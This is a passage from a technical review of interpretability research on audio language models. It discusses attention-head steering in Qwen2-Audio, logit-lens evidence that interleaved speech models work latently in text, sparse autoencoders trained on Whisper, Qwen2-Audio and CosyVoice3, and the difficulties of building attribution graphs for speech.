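They then correlated this sum with whether the model answered correctly, and kept the 20 heads out of 1,024 with the strongest correlations, positive or negative. The set can therefore include heads that attend more to the recording when the model answers incorrectly.

In Qwen2-Audio, the 20 heads are in layers 14, 18 to 24, and 26. This agrees well with Chen and colleagues' finding that sound starts to affect the text in Qwen at around layer 18, even though the two groups used quite different methods.

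To strengthen the effect of the recording, Glazer and colleagues ran each question twice, once with the sound and once with silence. They took the difference between the two runs at the last token, averaged it over the selected layers, and added a multiple of it to the model's final vector. On MMAU, a benchmark of questions about speech, music and other sounds, accuracy went up by as much as 8 points:

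| Model | Before | After | Gain with randomly chosen heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 49.20% | 57.25% | 2.2 points |
| R1-AQA | 64.50% | 69.40% | 2.0 points |

This procedure uses the heads only to choose layers. A more direct version changed the heads' output and raised Qwen2-Audio's score to 54.30%, compared with 49.42% for random heads. This is better evidence that these particular heads matter. An attribution graph could also show what information they carry from each audio position, but not why they attend to those positions.

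### Do speech models work in text?

Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026), in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, studied models built on Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 that take in and produce both text and speech tokens. The training data included sentences that switch between the two partway through, but no transcription task. The researchers applied the logit lens to the speech positions and checked which kind of token it favoured at each depth. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, they found three phases:

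- speech tokens dominate up to about layer 2
- text tokens dominate from there to about layer 25
- speech tokens dominate again in layers 26 to 28, just before the output

The text in the middle phase is often correct. In one model, the written form of a spoken word was the lens's top token for nearly 40% of words and among its top 50 for nearly 80%. An early version of the paper gives a headline figure, saying the word was among the top candidates in up to 77% of cases.

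This test is lenient, because a word counts as found if it appears at any of its positions in any layer. A word that covers ten speech tokens in a 28-layer model gets 280 chances. Random text tokens almost never appeared in the same lists, so chance alone can't explain the result. But the test prompts are short sentences full of words like "the", "of" and "is", which a lens might rank highly everywhere. Searching for the words of a different prompt would be a stricter baseline.

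The transcription can build up as the word goes on. The lens first gives "pack" for "Pakistan" and "king" for "kingdom", and it sometimes settles on a similar word, such as "line" for "lime".

The next word also appears in the lens's top 50 for nearly 40% of words in the Llama models. After a spoken "The capital of the United Kingdom is", the lens shows "London", which the speaker never said. Sternberg and colleagues found no consistent order between transcription and prediction across their data.

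Across the training setups tested, the effect was clearest in models that both started from a text model and were trained on interleaved data, and weak when either was missing. This is one reason to be careful about extending the result to Qwen2-Audio or other models that take in soft tokens.

A word that the lens reads from a middle layer may have no effect on the answer. Suppose the output direction for "London" is (1, 0) and a middle-layer vector is (4, 3). The lens gives "London" a score of 4. But if the later layers and the output directions for speech tokens use only the second number, setting the first to 0 doesn't change the spoken answer. Models that transcribed better also tended to be more factually accurate (a rank correlation of 0.70), which Sternberg and colleagues describe as an association rather than a mechanism. To test whether the model uses the word, they could replace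 the "London" direction with the "Paris" direction and check whether the spoken answer changes.

### Sparse dictionaries for sound

A lens can find only directions that match vocabulary tokens, and there is no token for a hoarse voice or a slamming door. Sparse autoencoders don't have this restriction. *AR&D* (Faisal, Ta and colleagues, 2026) trains them on the language model inside Qwen2-Audio. *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) trains them on HuBERT and the encoder of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues, 2026) trains them on CosyVoice3, which turns text into speech.

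| | Faisal and colleagues | Aparin and colleagues | Koriagin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the SAEs sit | Language-model layers 5, 16 and 26 | Every encoder layer | Several language-model layers |
| Evidence for labels | Captions of the four top clips | Listening, averaged spectrograms, captions of 2-second chunks | 1-second clips, text, or both |
| What steering changes | The emotion or gender in the answer | False detections of speech | Laughter, voice and speed |

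Faisal and colleagues choose clips for each feature by multiplying its mean activation by its coverage, the share of the clip's tokens on which it is active. In a ten-token clip, a feature with an activation of 10 on one token has a mean of 1 and a coverage of 0.1, so the clip scores 0.1. If the feature instead has an activation of 1 on all ten tokens, the clip scores 1. This scoring suits sustained sounds such as rain or music, but for a door slam it could rank a clip with faint, constant activation above the one with the clearest slam.

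An audio model then captions the four best clips, and a language model summarises what the captions have in common. Experts who listened to the clips for 50 features rated the names 4.29 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.13 for names made from the model's raw activations. In the causal test, raising a feature changed the model's answer from "neutral" to "happy" for 75% of recordings and from "happy" to "angry" for 47%. Changing raw activations did so for 13% and 4%. Changing other features from the same dictionary would have been a closer control.

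Whisper sometimes transcribes speech that isn't there. Aparin and colleagues found the features that best predict these errors and shifted those features away from the values that predict an error. This cut false detections by 70% with a negligible increase in transcription errors on real speech. They counted a false detection whenever Whisper's estimated probability that a recording contained no speech fell below a threshold, so the 70% figure doesn't directly measure invented words.

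When Aparin and colleagues trained again from different random starting values, over half of their features reappeared. This looks much better than the 2% or so that Shabalin and Piotrowski reported for transcoders on text, but the figures are hard to compare because Aparin and colleagues matched features by when they were active, not by direction. They also had to remove 19–27% of the features to erase one concept. A graph that needed a fifth of the dictionary to represent an accent would be unreadable, although they present this result as a sign of good separation.

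In CosyVoice3, text and speech tokens share one sequence. Koriagin and colleagues classified features by whether their 20 strongest activations fell on text or speech tokens, and called a feature mixed if neither kind made up 80% of those activations. The share of mixed features was 40.9% at layer 14 and 4.1% at layer 20, where 74.3% were speech features.

Their steering results are the most striking of the three. Raising a laughter feature at layer 20 increased a separate classifier's estimate of the probability of laughter from 0.015 to 0.791. Steering another feature lengthened the same sentences from 3.96 seconds to 10.57, or shortened them to 2.75. They chose candidate features partly by steering a few samples and measuring the result, so steering a typical feature probably has a smaller effect.

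Gemini, Google's language model, tested the labels by picking out new examples that fit them. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, text features scored 0.921, speech features 0.653 and mixed features 0.558. Gemini also wrote the labels, so even these scores may be too high.

### What an audio attribution graph would need

The dictionaries above are all SAEs, so a graph would also need transcoders for the language model's MLPs, trained and tested on audio positions.

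The graph would be about as large as one for a picture. CosyVoice3 uses 25 speech tokens per second, or one for every 40 milliseconds. At Gemma 3 4B's depth and sparsity, that gives:

| Input | Tokens | Candidate feature nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds of speech | 250 | 408,000 |
| Its transcript, if it has 25 one-token words | 25 | 40,800 |
| One minute of speech | 1,500 | 2,448,000 |

At that speaking rate, an average word covers ten speech tokens. The tokenizer divides time evenly, regardless of word boundaries, so a word covers more tokens when spoken slowly. A readable graph would have to group nodes by word, using forced alignment. But nodes for "king" and "kingdom" may both be active within one spoken word, and merging all ten positions would hide the change from one to the other. Sternberg and colleagues found that the signal for a word tends to be strong at only one or two positions,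 so it may be better to keep those separate and merge the rest.

Labeling is harder still, because the vowel, the speaker's pitch and mood, and the noise of the room all shape the same sound wave. A transcript of "I'm fine" doesn't show whether the speaker is cheerful or furious, but the speech tokens may contain both the words and the tone.

In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on Whisper's encoder, which Qwen2-Audio also uses. The classifiers identified the speaker's gender with 94.6% accuracy, clean versus noisy conditions with 90.0%, and the speaker's accent, out of four, with 97.0%. They used averages over a whole recording, so the results show that the encoder keeps this information alongside the words, but not that every 40-millisecond token contains all of it.

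A researcher therefore has to hear a feature's examples. A spectrogram, which plots the frequencies in a sound over time, can show a rising pitch, but most people can't tell from it whether the speaker is being sarcastic. Captions may leave out the accent or the breath that activates the feature. Listening is also difficult, because one token lasts 40 milliseconds, which is too short to recognise much. The one-second clips from CosyVoice3 cover 25 tokens, and the feature may respond to only one of them. Aparin and colleagues join the active moments together before captioning them, which removes the irrelevant audio but creates a sound that doesn't occur in any of the original recordings.

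Listening is also slow. Playing 20 one-second clips for each of 1,000 features takes five and a half hours, and most people would need to hear them more than once. Synthetic speech could speed this up by producing the same sentence in two voices. A feature that stays active in both recordings probably isn't about the speaker. The same pairs could test the finished graph, but the words will rarely fall on exactly the same tokens, so researchers would have to align them before copying features from one recording to the other.

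Some mistakes would still start in the audio encoder, outside the graph. Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues made 700 synthetic recordings in which an unexpected word sounds like a more likely one, such as "white lice" for "white rice". Qwen2-Audio transcribed the more likely word in 251 of them. Their experiments indicate that this bias arises partly in the encoder. A graph of Qwen2-Audio's language model might show a clear path from the audio tokens to "rice", with no sign that the speaker said "lice".
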